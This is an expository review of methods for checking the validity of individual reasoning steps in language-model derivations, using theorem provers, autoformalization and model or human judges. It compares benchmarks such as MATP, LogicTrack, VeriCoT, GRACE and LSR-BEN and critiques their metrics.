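*ARCHE* (2025) asked models to reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions of scientific papers and counted the steps that were both valid and relevant to the final answer. Grok-4, a model from xAI, wrote 20.1 steps on average, of which 4.9 qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight or nine, and also had few that qualified. Reconstructing someone else's argument is a looser task than proving a theorem, so the proportions may not carry over to logic problems, but they show that a derivation's length is a poor measure of how much reasoning it contains.

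The strict score is easiest to justify when someone will use the individual steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, cites debugging, education and agents that use software tools, where one wrong intermediate step can do harm even if the final answer is right.

### Separating the premises from the inferences

A model can fail because it lost track of what it had been told or because it could not work out what followed, and none of these scores distinguishes the two. *DeduCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) separates them by supplying the first k correct steps of a solution, letting the model continue, and checking whether it has the right result l steps later. Increasing k gives the model more to read, while increasing l makes it infer further on its own.

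In one of their problems, Yasna wants to finish a 60-page book and a 12-page book in six weeks and needs to know how many pages to read a day. With k = 2, the model receives both totals, 72 pages and 42 days, and only has to divide. With k = 0, it also has to compute the totals.

Pandey and colleagues applied this to 165 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, after changing the numbers. Llama-3.3-70B was right 89% of the time one step ahead and 71% five steps ahead. Its average accuracy barely changed with the number of supplied steps, from 80% with one to 79% with five. A conference version of *DeduCE* reports the same pattern on PrOntoQA, where the number of steps the model had to produce was the main source of error.

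*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of how language models reason, describes theoretical work in which early mistakes compound and the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially. In these results, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell with distance, but more slowly than it would if errors at each step were independent. Five independent steps at 89% accuracy would give a correct answer 56% of the time, compared with the 71% the model achieved.

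Much of the fall on GSM8K came from arithmetic, however, with calculation mistakes more common than logical ones. The new numbers also made some of the stories absurd, such as one in which two vampires arrive in a village of 33 people and each turns 95 people into vampires every night. Pandey and colleagues also argue that memorisation had hidden the weakness, because the models got every step right on the original problems. But they had already discarded problems whose original version a model got wrong, so we would expect near-perfect scores on the rest.

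The separation is less clear on longer problems. In a second test, on computer-generated arithmetic with up to 12 steps, Llama-3.3-70B's score again changed fairly little, from 65% with one supplied step to 58% with twelve. Qwen-2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 80% to 20%, so having more correct reasoning to read itself seriously hurt its performance.

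## How can a theorem prover check reasoning written in ordinary language?

Saparov and He's program could turn derivations back into logic because the models had copied the sentence forms of a small grammar. Models normally write more freely. A theorem prover, software that tests whether a formal statement follows from formal premises, can check much harder inferences than PrOntoQA's, but it accepts only formulas. In all the systems below, a language model therefore translates the derivation into formulas first, and the prover checks the translation.

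### Looking for a contradiction

The checker first splits the derivation into steps, often one per sentence. A language model then translates the premises, the query and the steps into logical formulas. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes this task, called autoformalization, as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of a sentence. The formulas need a common vocabulary. If a premise uses wumpus(x) and a step uses isWumpus(x), the prover treats them as unrelated properties.

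The prover then has to establish that the premises P entail a step S. It can't go through every possible situation one by one, because there are infinitely many. Instead it adds the negation of the step to the premises and looks for a contradiction:

P ⊨ S if and only if P together with ¬S is contradictory

Logicians call this proof by refutation. It is the same argument as trying to imagine a bald Alex and failing. Take the step "Alex is a tumpus". For Vampire, the prover that Zheng and colleagues use, the input would be:

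```
fof(premise_1, axiom, ![X] : (wumpus(X) => tumpus(X))).
fof(premise_2, axiom, ![X] : (tumpus(X) => furry(X))).
fof(premise_3, axiom, wumpus(alex)).
fof(step_1, conjecture, tumpus(alex)).
```

Here `![X]` means "for every X", and "conjecture" marks the statement to test. Vampire negates the conjecture and so assumes that Alex is not a tumpus. Applying the first premise to Alex gives "if Alex is a wumpus, Alex is a tumpus". Together with the third premise, this implies that Alex is a tumpus, which contradicts the assumption, so the step is valid.

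If the prover finds no contradiction, the step may be false or merely unsupported. To tell these apart, the checker runs a second test, adding the step itself to the premises instead of its negation.

| Step | Premises plus negated step | Premises plus step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex is a tumpus | Contradictory | Consistent | Valid |
| Alex is not furry | Consistent | Contradictory | Refuted |
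| Alex is brown | Consistent | Consistent | Undecided |
| Any step, from contradictory premises | Contradictory | Contradictory | Error |

"Undecided" can also mean that the prover stopped before finding an answer. If the premises entail a step, a good enough prover will eventually find the contradiction, but if they don't, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every such question in first-order logic. Unfinished searches are rare on short benchmark problems but matter more in mathematics. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully models formalize mathematical reasoning, gives each statement and its negation to a language model trained to write formal proofs. If that model proves neither in two attempts, the result is "inconclusive", which is little evidence of whether the statement is true.

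### Three algorithms and six classes

Zheng and colleagues based a system called MATP on this test and applied it to 10,830 derivations from ten models on 1,083 problems. The problems came from ProofWriter, FOLIO and PrOntoQA-OOD, a successor to PrOntoQA that also uses words like "or". GPT-4o translates the premises, the steps and the query in one pass so it can reuse the same predicates throughout. A script then rewrites the formulas for Vampire and repairs small errors such as a missing bracket.

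MATP's first algorithm takes a statement and a set of premises, runs both tests and returns true, false, unknown or error. The second algorithm applies the first to the query. If the verdict differs from the reference label, MATP discards the translation and requests another, for a total of up to three attempts. Once the verdict matches the label, MATP tests every step against the original premises.

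The third algorithm tests whether the derivation is sufficient. It goes through the correct steps in order and adds each one to a proof path unless the path already entails it. It then tests whether the path alone gives the query its correct label.

In the wumpus proof with the harmless false step, the algorithm first adds "Alex is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a tumpus" to the path. It skips "no tumpus is a wumpus" because it is false, and "Alex is a tumpus" because the path already entails it. It then adds "every tumpus is furry". The path now entails "Alex is furry", so that step adds nothing new, and the derivation contains a proof.

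Everything on that path is a premise the model repeated. The published algorithm would therefore also find a proof path in a derivation that copied the three premises and answered "true" without inferring anything. Searching for a path can't distinguish deduction from regurgitation when the model regurgitates the right premises, although Zheng and colleagues present it as a way to do so.

MATP sorts derivations by whether the answer is right, whether all steps are correct, and, for right answers, whether there is a proof path.

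| Class | Answer | All steps correct | Proof path | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | Yes | Yes | The complete wumpus proof |
| T2 | Right | No | Yes | The same proof with "No tumpus is a wumpus" |
| T3 | Right | Yes | No | The derivation that stops at "Alex is a tumpus" |
| T4 | Right | No | No | A model invents "Sally is a gorpus" and builds its argument on it |
| F1 | Wrong | Yes | Not considered | The complete wumpus proof, then "false" |
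| F2 | Wrong | No | Not considered | "No wumpus is furry", then "false" |

F1 includes both GPT-4o's correct proof that Bob is white, which preceded a wrong answer, and a derivation in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote "Every lorpus is a numpus" twenty times and got no further. The size of F1 therefore doesn't show how often a model proved the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues rank the classes from T1 down to F2 in the order of the table, which puts GPT-4o's proof below an argument from an invented fact. This ranking is odd because the system is meant to assess more than the final answer.

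The sorting was tested on correct derivations from PrOntoQA-OOD that had been damaged in known ways, for instance by inserting a negated premise or replacing key steps with irrelevant ones. MATP correctly classified all 150 derivations in T1, T2 and T3, and 48 of the 50 in T4. Slight mistranslations caused both errors. These derivations were much tidier than what models usually write, so the result mostly shows that the algorithms work when the translation is accurate.

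### What a step may rest on

MATP tests each step against all the premises, regardless of which ones the model used. Suppose a model writes only "Alex is a wumpus. So Alex is furry." Both sentences follow from the full set of premises, so MATP classifies the derivation as T1, even though the derivation never mentions tumpuses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that T1 includes derivations with skipped steps.

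The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built for LogicGraph is stricter about this. Their prompt requires the model to cite the facts, rules and earlier steps behind each new step, and the prover Prover9 tests the step against those alone. It then tests whether the premises used anywhere in the solution entail the final conclusion. In one of their problems, the goal is to prove that a research team completes a study of drought-resistant wheat. A model cited two statements:

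- The team does its fieldwork in spring or in summer.
- If it does its fieldwork in summer, it completes the study.

From these it concluded that the team completes the study, ignoring the possibility of spring fieldwork. Prover9 rejected the step. MATP would have accepted it, because the problem's other premises cover the spring case and the conclusion is true.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite way, when a step follows from earlier steps but the problem's premises refute it. Take "No tumpus is a wumpus. Alex is a tumpus. So Alex is not a wumpus." The last step follows from the first two, but MATP marks it false if the problem's premises refute it. A checker that looks only at the cited steps may call it valid. This happens in *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), whose system lets a step rest on any earlier step, even one the prover has rejected. Wu and colleagues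 let later steps use only verified conclusions.

MATP checks whether a statement is true given the problem, while the citation-based checkers test whether the model's inference was good. The second check is closer to the definition of a valid step, but the first may be more useful to someone who wants to rely on a single line of a derivation. Neither limits how much one step may do, so a model can cite every premise and jump straight to the answer.

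Citations don't help if the model cites something it was not given. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model divide each step into a context, which lists premises and earlier conclusions; an explanation, which states any background knowledge, such as that a father is a parent; and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini formalizes all three parts, and the prover Z3 tests by refutation whether the context and explanation together entail the conclusion.

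A step can pass that test by relying on a premise that the context doesn't support. If the context says only "Alex is a wumpus" and the explanation adds "wumpuses are brown", then "Alex is brown" follows. A step can also use the query itself as a premise. In a derivation that Hu and colleagues print, the last step lists among its premises that the hypothesis states "Sally is not bitter", which was the statement to prove. That was harmless because an earlier step had already proved it, but a model could assume its answer in the same way.

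LogicTrack therefore adds a fidelity check with three conditions. The assertions must come from the premises and not the query, any common knowledge must be acceptable, and everything must be jointly consistent. The score for a step is

λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Fidelity is 1 if all the checks pass and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if Z3 proves the conclusion and 0 if Z3 refutes it or can't read the translation even after retries. An undecided step gets partial credit, and LogicTrack uses the scores to decide when a model should redo a step.

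Both halves of the score may reward unsupported reasoning. Hu and colleagues justify partial credit by saying that a step may exceed the solver's abilities without being wrong. But the scheme has no separate category for a step that doesn't follow, such as "Alex is brown" with no explanation, so that step seems to earn the same credit. The fidelity check relies partly on GPT-4o-mini, which is prompted to judge leniently whether an assumption conflicts with the context. It could easily accept "Wumpuses are brown", which nothing in the wumpus problem contradicts or supports.

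### LogicTrack's metrics

LogicTrack's appendix defines five metrics. For each problem, let ρ be the number of verified steps divided by the number of steps. Suppose a model writes four derivations of four steps each:

- The first has four verified steps and a right answer.
- The second has three verified steps and a right answer.
- The third has four verified steps and a wrong answer.
- The fourth has no verified steps and a right answer.

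| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accuracy (OA) | Share of right answers | 75% |
| Verified ratio (VR) | Average of ρ | 69% |
| Unverified ratio (UR) | Average of 1 − ρ | 31% |
| Verified utility (VU) | Share of all problems with a right answer and every step verified | 25% |
| Verification-weighted accuracy (VWA) | Average of ρ, with wrong answers counted as zero | 44% |

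The main text describes verified utility differently, as answer accuracy "restricted to all fully verified steps". This seems to mean the share of fully verified derivations that reach the right answer, which would be 50% here instead of 25%. The appendix formula is unambiguous, so it is the safer guide to the published numbers.

A step can be sound and still go unverified, because the unverified ratio combines steps that Z3 refuted with steps that it could not decide or could not parse. The ratio can also be high when there are no steps. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio was 100% on a set of science questions because it answered without any reasoning. Conversely, the main text describes verified steps as those that pass the solver's checks, so a step that adds an unsupported assumption may count as verified.

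### Supplying what the text leaves out

Reasoning in ordinary language leaves a lot unstated. If a price is described as low and a rule applies to prices that are not high, any reader will see that the rule applies, but a prover cannot apply it without an added premise that low means not high. MATP adds no such background knowledge. Two other systems do, and they have to avoid adding too much.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each reasoning step into a formal language and checks it against the statements accepted so far, starting with none. If it can't translate a step, it labels the step "untranslatable". If the accepted statements contradict the step, VeriCoT reports a contradiction. If they entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it. Otherwise, a language model looks for premises that would make the step follow, drawing on the question, any source document and common sense.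 If it finds premises consistent with the accepted statements, VeriCoT accepts both the premises and the step. If not, it labels the step "ungrounded".

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step in the derivation is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing accepted so far mentions age, so the model supplies a common-sense premise from which the step follows, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues add that the system would report the mistaken step "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction, but with this premise it would not, because someone who is 12 is both at most 15 and at most 18. To get a contradiction, the system also needs a lower limit on Charlie's age, which a reader can easily overlook, for instance that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

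Searching for premises lets VeriCoT verify many more derivations. On ProofWriter, it passed 45% with the search and 3% without it. But a system that may add premises can make almost any step follow, so the reliability of its verdict depends on the premises. A model judge found 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable on tax-law questions and 93% on biomedical ones. It considered only 77% of those for ProofWriter necessary, which is unsurprising because ProofWriter problems are supposed to contain everything a solver needs.

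*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) checks an argument as a whole. A language model turns the text into a short Python program that lists its claims, definitions and conclusions, along with any common knowledge the model treats as necessary. The program stops if the claims contradict one another, if the common knowledge contradicts the claims, or if the target conclusion appears among the definitions or common knowledge. Otherwise, Z3 tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. Pei and colleagues never caught a model adding the conclusion to the definitions or common knowledge, but the safeguard only detects an exact copy. For the wumpus problem, "everything is furry" would pass this check and still prove the conclusion.

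Common knowledge helped on realistic text but hurt on artificial problems. With GPT-4o as the translator, it raised the accuracy of FoVer's verdicts on model-written answers to StrategyQA's general-knowledge questions from 68% to 83%, counting only the programs that ran. On ProofWriter, it reduced the share of programs that ran from 97% to 91%, because the benchmark's rules often contradict the real world. It also helped a little on FOLIO, where some problems depend on facts that appear only in the official formulas. In one problem, the formulas include the fact that Lily is a customer, but the English text does not.

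### How accurate are the checkers?

The published figures measure different things.

| System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATP | Verdicts on steps against human labels (macro F1) | 94% on PrOntoQA-OOD, 91% on ProofWriter, 84% on FOLIO |
| MATP | Share of derivations it could analyse | 99% on PrOntoQA-OOD, 99% on ProofWriter, 68% on FOLIO |
| LogicGraph's evaluator | Agreement with experts | 98.8% of steps, 95.2% of proofs |
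| FoVer | Agreement with human labels on model-written derivations | 59–68% on StrategyQA, 74–78% on MuSiQue |
| VeriCoT | Share of right answers among derivations that passed | 94% on ProofWriter, 84% on biomedical questions, 87% on tax law |
| LogicTrack | None reported | – |

A macro F1 score averages the checker's F1 scores for the three verdicts, counting each equally however rare it is. Each verdict's F1 score combines how often the checker was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave the verdict when it should have. If a sample contains a single refuted step and the checker misses it, the macro score falls to about 67% even if everything else is nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues labelled 20 problems per model and benchmark, 600 in total. On PrOntoQA-OOD, MATP scored 100% for eight of the ten models but 55% for Llama-3.1-70B. On ProofWriter, it scored 52% for DeepSeek-R1.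 A few rare verdicts probably explain such swings, so the averages are less precise than they look.

MATP could not analyse 31.9% of the derivations on FOLIO. For about 4%, the translation didn't run. For the other 28%, it ran, but the verdict on the query still did not match the reference label after three attempts. MATP returns no verdicts on steps in either case, so the 84% very likely describes only the stories that were easier to translate.

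LogicGraph's evaluator had an easier task because Wu and colleagues generated their problems from formulas. It already has a correct formula for every premise and only has to translate the model's conclusions. The models also wrote in a fixed format with explicit citations. The experts were four of the paper's co-authors, and the paper doesn't report how many steps they judged. The 98.8% agreement is believable under these conditions but shouldn't be expected on free text.

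FoVer's figures come closest to that case, since they concern derivations that language models wrote in response to ordinary questions. FoVer counts a program that doesn't run as an error. Asking the same models whether the derivation was logical gave better results than FoVer on StrategyQA and worse ones on MuSiQue, whose questions are more concrete. VeriCoT's figures are about answers rather than steps, so they don't show how often it passes a bad step. They do show that passing is a good sign, since 94% of the ProofWriter answers that passed were right, compared with 76% of all its ProofWriter answers.

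### What goes wrong in translation

The prover itself is hardly ever the problem. Zheng and colleagues traced most of MATP's failures to the translation, and found these errors among others:

- GPT-4o turned "Alex is a gorpus, a sterpus, a numpus, or a gorpus" into a claim that Alex is all of them.
- It translated a sentence about a song by the boy band BtoB 4u without recording that BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the argument needed.
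- It read "either a plant or an animal" as allowing both, although the prompt had warned about this.
- It used different predicates for "referee observer" in two premises, which broke the link between them.

Translation errors can make a correct step fail the check. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the trivially true statement "a pet dog is a type of pet", but GPT-4o translated it as "every dog is a pet", which the premises didn't establish. MATP marked the step as unknown and moved the derivation from T1 to T2. Canoğlu and Qara found that such rejections depend heavily on a step's wording. In their tests, Prover9 accepted 93% of steps overall and rejected only 2.8% of those that used modus ponens, but it rejected 21% to 29% of steps that paraphrased a statement or combined several inferences. Some of these steps were no doubt faulty, but they are also the hardest to translate, and Canoğlu and Qara warn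 that a failed check does not show that a step is invalid.

Translation errors can also make a bad step pass. If "or" becomes "and" in the sentence about Alex, the unsupported step "Alex is a sterpus" becomes valid. The worst case is a translation that makes the premises contradictory, because every step then follows from them. Suppose anyone who orders either tea or coffee gets a biscuit, and Ann ordered both and got none. These premises are consistent if "either … or" excludes ordering both, but contradictory if it doesn't. Canoğlu and Qara use a prover to settle queries that a model had answered "uncertain", and 41 of the 52 wrong answers this produced came from contradictory translations. MATP avoids this by reporting an error when it can prove both a statement and its negation.

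Better translators than the ones in these tests are now available, but they have not solved the problem. Canoğlu and Qara had five models from 2025 and 2026 translate whole problems for Prover9, and the resulting answers were right on 97% of ProofWriter problems but only 78% of FOLIO problems. Most of the five were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

### Retrying until the verdict matches the label

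MATP rejects a translation if the prover's verdict on the query differs from the reference label. This catches many bad translations, but it limits MATP to problems whose answers are already known. An inaccurate translation can also pass the check if it leads to the right answer.

Suppose GPT-4o mistranslates a certain story every time, and each wrong translation has a one-in-three chance of matching the label. MATP would then accept a wrong translation 33% of the time with one attempt and about 70% of the time with three independent attempts. The actual increase should be smaller because attempts on the same story probably resemble one another, which would also explain why so many FOLIO cases still failed after three.

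The check can also miss translation errors that make the premises stronger, such as turning "or" into "and". Anything that follows from a set of premises still follows from stronger ones, so if the label is "true", the query can still be proved, and the check will detect the error only if the premises become contradictory. Every query in the PrOntoQA-OOD sample has the label "true", so the near-perfect agreement with labels there is weaker evidence of good translation than it seems. However, a separate comparison of 300 premises with formulas written by hand also found no errors.

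On FOLIO, a similar comparison found that 88% of the translated premises were equivalent to the official formulas. A typical story has about five premises, so if errors were independent, only about 54% of stories would have every premise translated correctly. Yet MATP's verdict matched the label in 68% of cases. Errors may cluster in difficult stories, and some differences from the official formulas are harmless. But some stories quite likely got the right verdict from a wrong translation, and the verdicts on their individual steps can't be trusted.

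When a problem's label is wrong, a correct translation fails the check, while a mistranslation can pass. Zheng and colleagues found a FOLIO problem in which a faulty official formula may have caused a wrong label, and they list six more with similar faults. FoVer doesn't use the labels, which let Pei and colleagues discover that some ProofWriter questions labeled "unknown" can be proved or disproved.

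### Tentative sentences and assumptions

Before translating, MATP removes sentences with expressions that sound uncertain, such as "possible", "contradict" and "not necessarily". This helps prevent mistranslations. "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus" means that the premises don't entail that Wren is a gorpus, but a translator could easily turn it into "Wren is not a gorpus". But if the correct answer is "unknown", the reasoning consists of sentences like this. Zheng and colleagues left out all problems with that label, so their results don't measure how well models justify that answer.

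The filter is more troublesome for proofs that begin with an assumption. Here is a sound proof that Alex is furry:

1. Suppose Alex is not furry.
2. Then Alex is not a tumpus.
3. So Alex is not a wumpus.
4. This contradicts the third premise.
5. Therefore Alex is furry.

The filter deletes the fourth sentence, which is the point of the argument, and perhaps the first. MATP then tests "Alex is not a tumpus" and "Alex is not a wumpus" against the premises and refutes both, although each follows from the assumption. The last sentence is true and forms a proof path on its own, so MATP puts a flawless proof in T2. If the model leaves out the last sentence and just answers "true", MATP puts the derivation in T4, the class for right answers with wrong steps and no proof.

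Wu and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They prompt the translator to give Prover9 the conclusion of a proof by contradiction and omit the assumption, since the prover will negate the conclusion anyway. This works if the whole argument is in one step, but if it is spread over several, as above, the second and third lines have no valid support. LogicTrack would probably reject them too, because the assumption comes from the query.

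A checker could handle such proofs by keeping the assumption attached to every step that depends on it. It would test "if Alex is not furry, then Alex is not a tumpus", which the premises do entail, instead of "Alex is not a tumpus" alone. It would drop the condition only when the proof reaches its contradiction. The checker would have to recognise where an assumption begins and ends, which model-written proofs don't always mark.

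## How well do people and language models find the faulty step?

A reader can judge a step without translating it into formulas, which avoids the main weakness of theorem-prover checks, but people are slow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to find the first mistake in model-written derivations for *LSR-BEN*, and each derivation took about ten minutes in their pilot. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's steps, is much faster. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it took about six seconds per derivation. How far to trust such judges is disputed, since their published scores range from under 40% to over 98%.

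### Earlier collections of graded steps

Researchers first collected step labels on a large scale in mathematics. PRM800K supplied them for training process reward models, which score each step of a derivation. The task in ProcessBench is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, and experts provided the answers. For PRMBench, a language model wrote faulty steps for each type of error on a list, and people checked that the errors were there.

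For ordinary text, ROSCOE (2023) offered automatic metrics for qualities such as faithfulness, informativeness and grammar. REVEAL (2024) added human labels for whether each step is logically correct and whether evidence supports it. In REVEAL, the model answers from memory, and the evidence comes from a later Wikipedia search. Pham and colleagues point out that the label "unsupported" may only mean that the search missed the right article.

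### Testing judges on the steps they dispute

Pham and colleagues' benchmark, GRACE, removes that ambiguity by giving the model all its source material at the start. Ten models wrote 160,000 derivations, with more than 640,000 steps, for exam questions from ReClor and LogiQA and for questions about sets of Wikipedia passages. Three model judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, then labelled every step as faithful or unfaithful to the context. All three agreed on 79.2% of the steps.

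The training set comes from derivations on which the judges largely agreed, and nobody checked those labels by hand. The test set comes from derivations on which the judges disagreed. It has 437 derivations with 2,044 steps, all labelled by people. Four annotators worked in two pairs. The members of each pair labelled the same steps independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GRACE, kappa was 0.82 on whether a step is faithful and 0.75 on which error category an unfaithful step belongs to. A kappa of 0.82 is high for steps chosen because they are hard. If each annotator flagged about 38% of steps as unfaithful, roughly the share in the test set, they would agree on 53% of steps by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on about 92%.

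Pham and colleagues then tested models on the same steps. The table gives step F1 scores for some of the judges. Step F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful steps that are flagged). "Trained" marks small models trained on GRACE's training set.

| Judge | Step F1, all questions | Step F1, examination questions |
|---|---|---|
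| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 37.3 |

A judge that flagged every step would score about 55 across all questions, assuming that the score treats unfaithful steps as the ones to find. The two untrained small models scored lower than that. If we treated one annotator as the judge and the other as the answer key, their 92% agreement would give a step F1 of about 89, so Gemini-3.1-Pro is somewhat below a trained person.

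The scores would be higher on ordinary steps, because most steps in GRACE's full collection caused no disagreement. Choosing steps on which three judges disagreed also lowers those judges' scores, since at least one of them must be wrong on each step. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three, while the Gemini and GPT models took no part. The small gap between Gemini-3.1-Pro and the best open models may therefore be even smaller on a neutral sample.

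### Finding the first wrong step

Steps that come after a mistake are hard to grade, because two careful annotators could disagree about whether an inference from a false claim is a second mistake. LSR-BEN follows ProcessBench in requiring only the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

It has 3,595 derivations by 15 models, about half of them flawed. Five of its nine areas are types of logical reasoning, each with its own source of problems:

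- Deductive problems come from FOLIO.
- Inductive ones ask for the rule behind some examples.
- Abductive ones ask for the root cause of an observation.
- Analogical ones ask which of four stories is most like a given one.
- Mixed ones come from a later version of LogiQA.

Three annotators examined each derivation. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their verdicts, in up to two rounds. Sun and colleagues discarded derivations that still had no majority verdict. Even then, the annotators found it harder to locate a mistake than to approve a sound derivation. On the mixed problems, all three agreed on 80.5% of the retained sound derivations but only 63.5% of the retained flawed ones.

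Sun and colleagues also threw out every derivation that the annotators considered sound but that ended in a wrong answer. This probably removed some annotation mistakes, but also genuine cases of a correct proof followed by a wrong answer, so LSR-BEN can't show how judges treat such cases.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed derivations, where the judge must name the exact faulty step, and its accuracy on sound ones. GRACE defines its F1 score differently. The table compares three general models and a process reward model trained on mathematics. The mathematics scores are from ProcessBench.

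| Judge | Mathematics | Deductive | Inductive | Abductive | Analogical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 48.3 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 44.9 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 42.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 35.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 8.5 | 49.4 | 36.7 |

The process reward model's skill at checking mathematics does not carry over to its other tasks. On abductive problems, it found the first mistake in only 4.5% of flawed derivations. Surprisingly, Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored lowest on deduction, the strictest kind of reasoning.

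Length probably explains part of this. The deductive derivations average 21 steps, compared with 8 for the mixed problems and 11 for the inductive ones, and a judge has to get every step right up to the first mistake. Gemini approved 68.5% of the sound deductive derivations, which average about 19 steps. If its false alarms were independent, a rate of about 2% per step would be enough to produce that result. Its accuracy on flawed derivations was lower, at 37.3%, and missed mistakes presumably contributed to that as well. FOLIO's unclear premises may add to the difficulty, since readers can disagree about whether a step that relies on an unstated assumption is valid.

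The general models in the table also ran without their thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before replying. When Sun and colleagues turned this mode on, GPT-5.5's deductive score rose from 35.2 to 43.0 and Gemini's from 48.3 to 50.1, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 44.9 to 41.0. The mode raised most judges' scores, but didn't bring any of them near their mathematics scores.

A judge can fail on a flawed derivation by objecting to a step before the mistake or by missing the mistake. Across all nine areas, the four best process reward models missed the mistake in 53% of flawed derivations and objected too early in 23%. The four best general models missed it in 27% and objected too early in 29%. Sun and colleagues conclude that both kinds of judge tend to overlook errors, because both do worse on flawed derivations than on sound ones. That conclusion doesn't fit GPT-5.5, which objected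 too early in 42% of flawed derivations and missed the mistake in only 18%. Some of its early objections may be reasonable complaints about skipped steps that the annotators accepted.

### Why the published scores disagree

Four groups have tested model judges on steps of logical derivations, and their results differ widely. The table also includes LSR-BEN's deductive problems, where judges must pick out a single step.

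| Test | What the judge decides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FineLogic | Whether the cited premises entail the conclusion: true or false | Over 98% accuracy |
| LogicGraph | Whether a step is valid, with a reference proof to consult | 77–87% accuracy |
| GRACE | Whether a step is faithful to the context | 46–81 F1 without special training |
| MATP | Whether a step is true, false or unknown given all the premises | 38–61 macro F1 |
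| LSR-BEN, deductive | Which step is the first wrong one | 22–48 F1 for general models |

The highest and lowest scores for judging individual steps come from FineLogic and MATP, and much of the gap is due to the labels. In the wumpus problem, the premises refute "Alex is not furry" and leave "Alex is brown" undecided. A judge that must answer true or false can call both false. In MATP's test, "false" is the wrong verdict for "Alex is brown", and this confusion lowers macro F1 sharply even if such steps are rare.

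Suppose that out of 100 steps, 90 follow from the premises, and the premises refute five and leave five undecided. A judge labels the 90 steps "true" and the other ten "false". Its accuracy is 100% if refuted and undecided steps share the label "false". If undecided steps have their own label, "unknown", its accuracy is 95% but its macro F1 is only 56%, the average of 100% for "true", 67% for "false" and 0% for "unknown".

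Several of the scores that Zheng and colleagues report seem to result from this arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 33.33% as a judge of GPT-4o's derivations on ProofWriter, exactly the score a judge would get by accepting every valid step and calling the only refuted one "unknown". GPT-4o scored 49.82% on DeepSeek-R1's derivations on PrOntoQA-OOD, the score a judge would get by wrongly rejecting one valid step out of about 140. Without the underlying counts, this explanation is only likely, but it fits another of their results. They asked the same two judges to sort the 200 derivations, most of them deliberately damaged, on which they had tested MATP. Fifty were intact proofs, and a judge had to accept every step of an intact proof to sort it correctly. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 96% of them and GPT-4o for 78%, which would be impossible if they were right about only half of all steps.

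However, GPT-4o rejected 54 correct steps in those 200 derivations. In the main test, Zheng and colleagues found that both judges often confused "false" with "unknown" and rejected correct steps whose justification was implicit or took several inferences.

The results also depend on what the judge reads. Zhou and colleagues give GPT-4.1-mini only a step's conclusion and cited premises, so it doesn't have to search a long problem for support. In MATP's test, the judge has to consider all the premises, and a conclusion can count as true even if the cited premises don't support it.

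The 98% figure is believable for such a narrow question, but it comes from only 200 steps. Three errors in 200 would be compatible with a true error rate of 4%. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many of those steps were invalid. If few were, the judge could have reached 98% while missing many of them.

Wu and colleagues tested judges on harder material for LogicGraph, whose problems require long proofs. The models that wrote the proofs often cited too few premises or invented an intermediate claim to reach the goal, and such steps can still read well. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human experts on 77% of steps, Gemini 3 Pro on 86%, and a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 87%. All three judges had a reference proof, which should have helped but may also lead a judge to reject a valid step that takes a different route.

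Changing a judge's instructions can affect its score as much as changing the model. When Pham and colleagues removed the description of the kinds of error to look for from their prompt, Gemma-4-31B's step F1 on the examination questions fell from 77.7 to 67.6 and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.5 to 65.3. Asking about one step at a time instead of all the steps together lowered Gemma's score from 77.7 to 69.4 but slightly raised Qwen's. A judge's accuracy in one study is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another, even if the model is the same. Anyone who relies on a judge needs to check it against human labels on the kind of derivation they want it to assess.

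### Do judges favour right answers or their own family?

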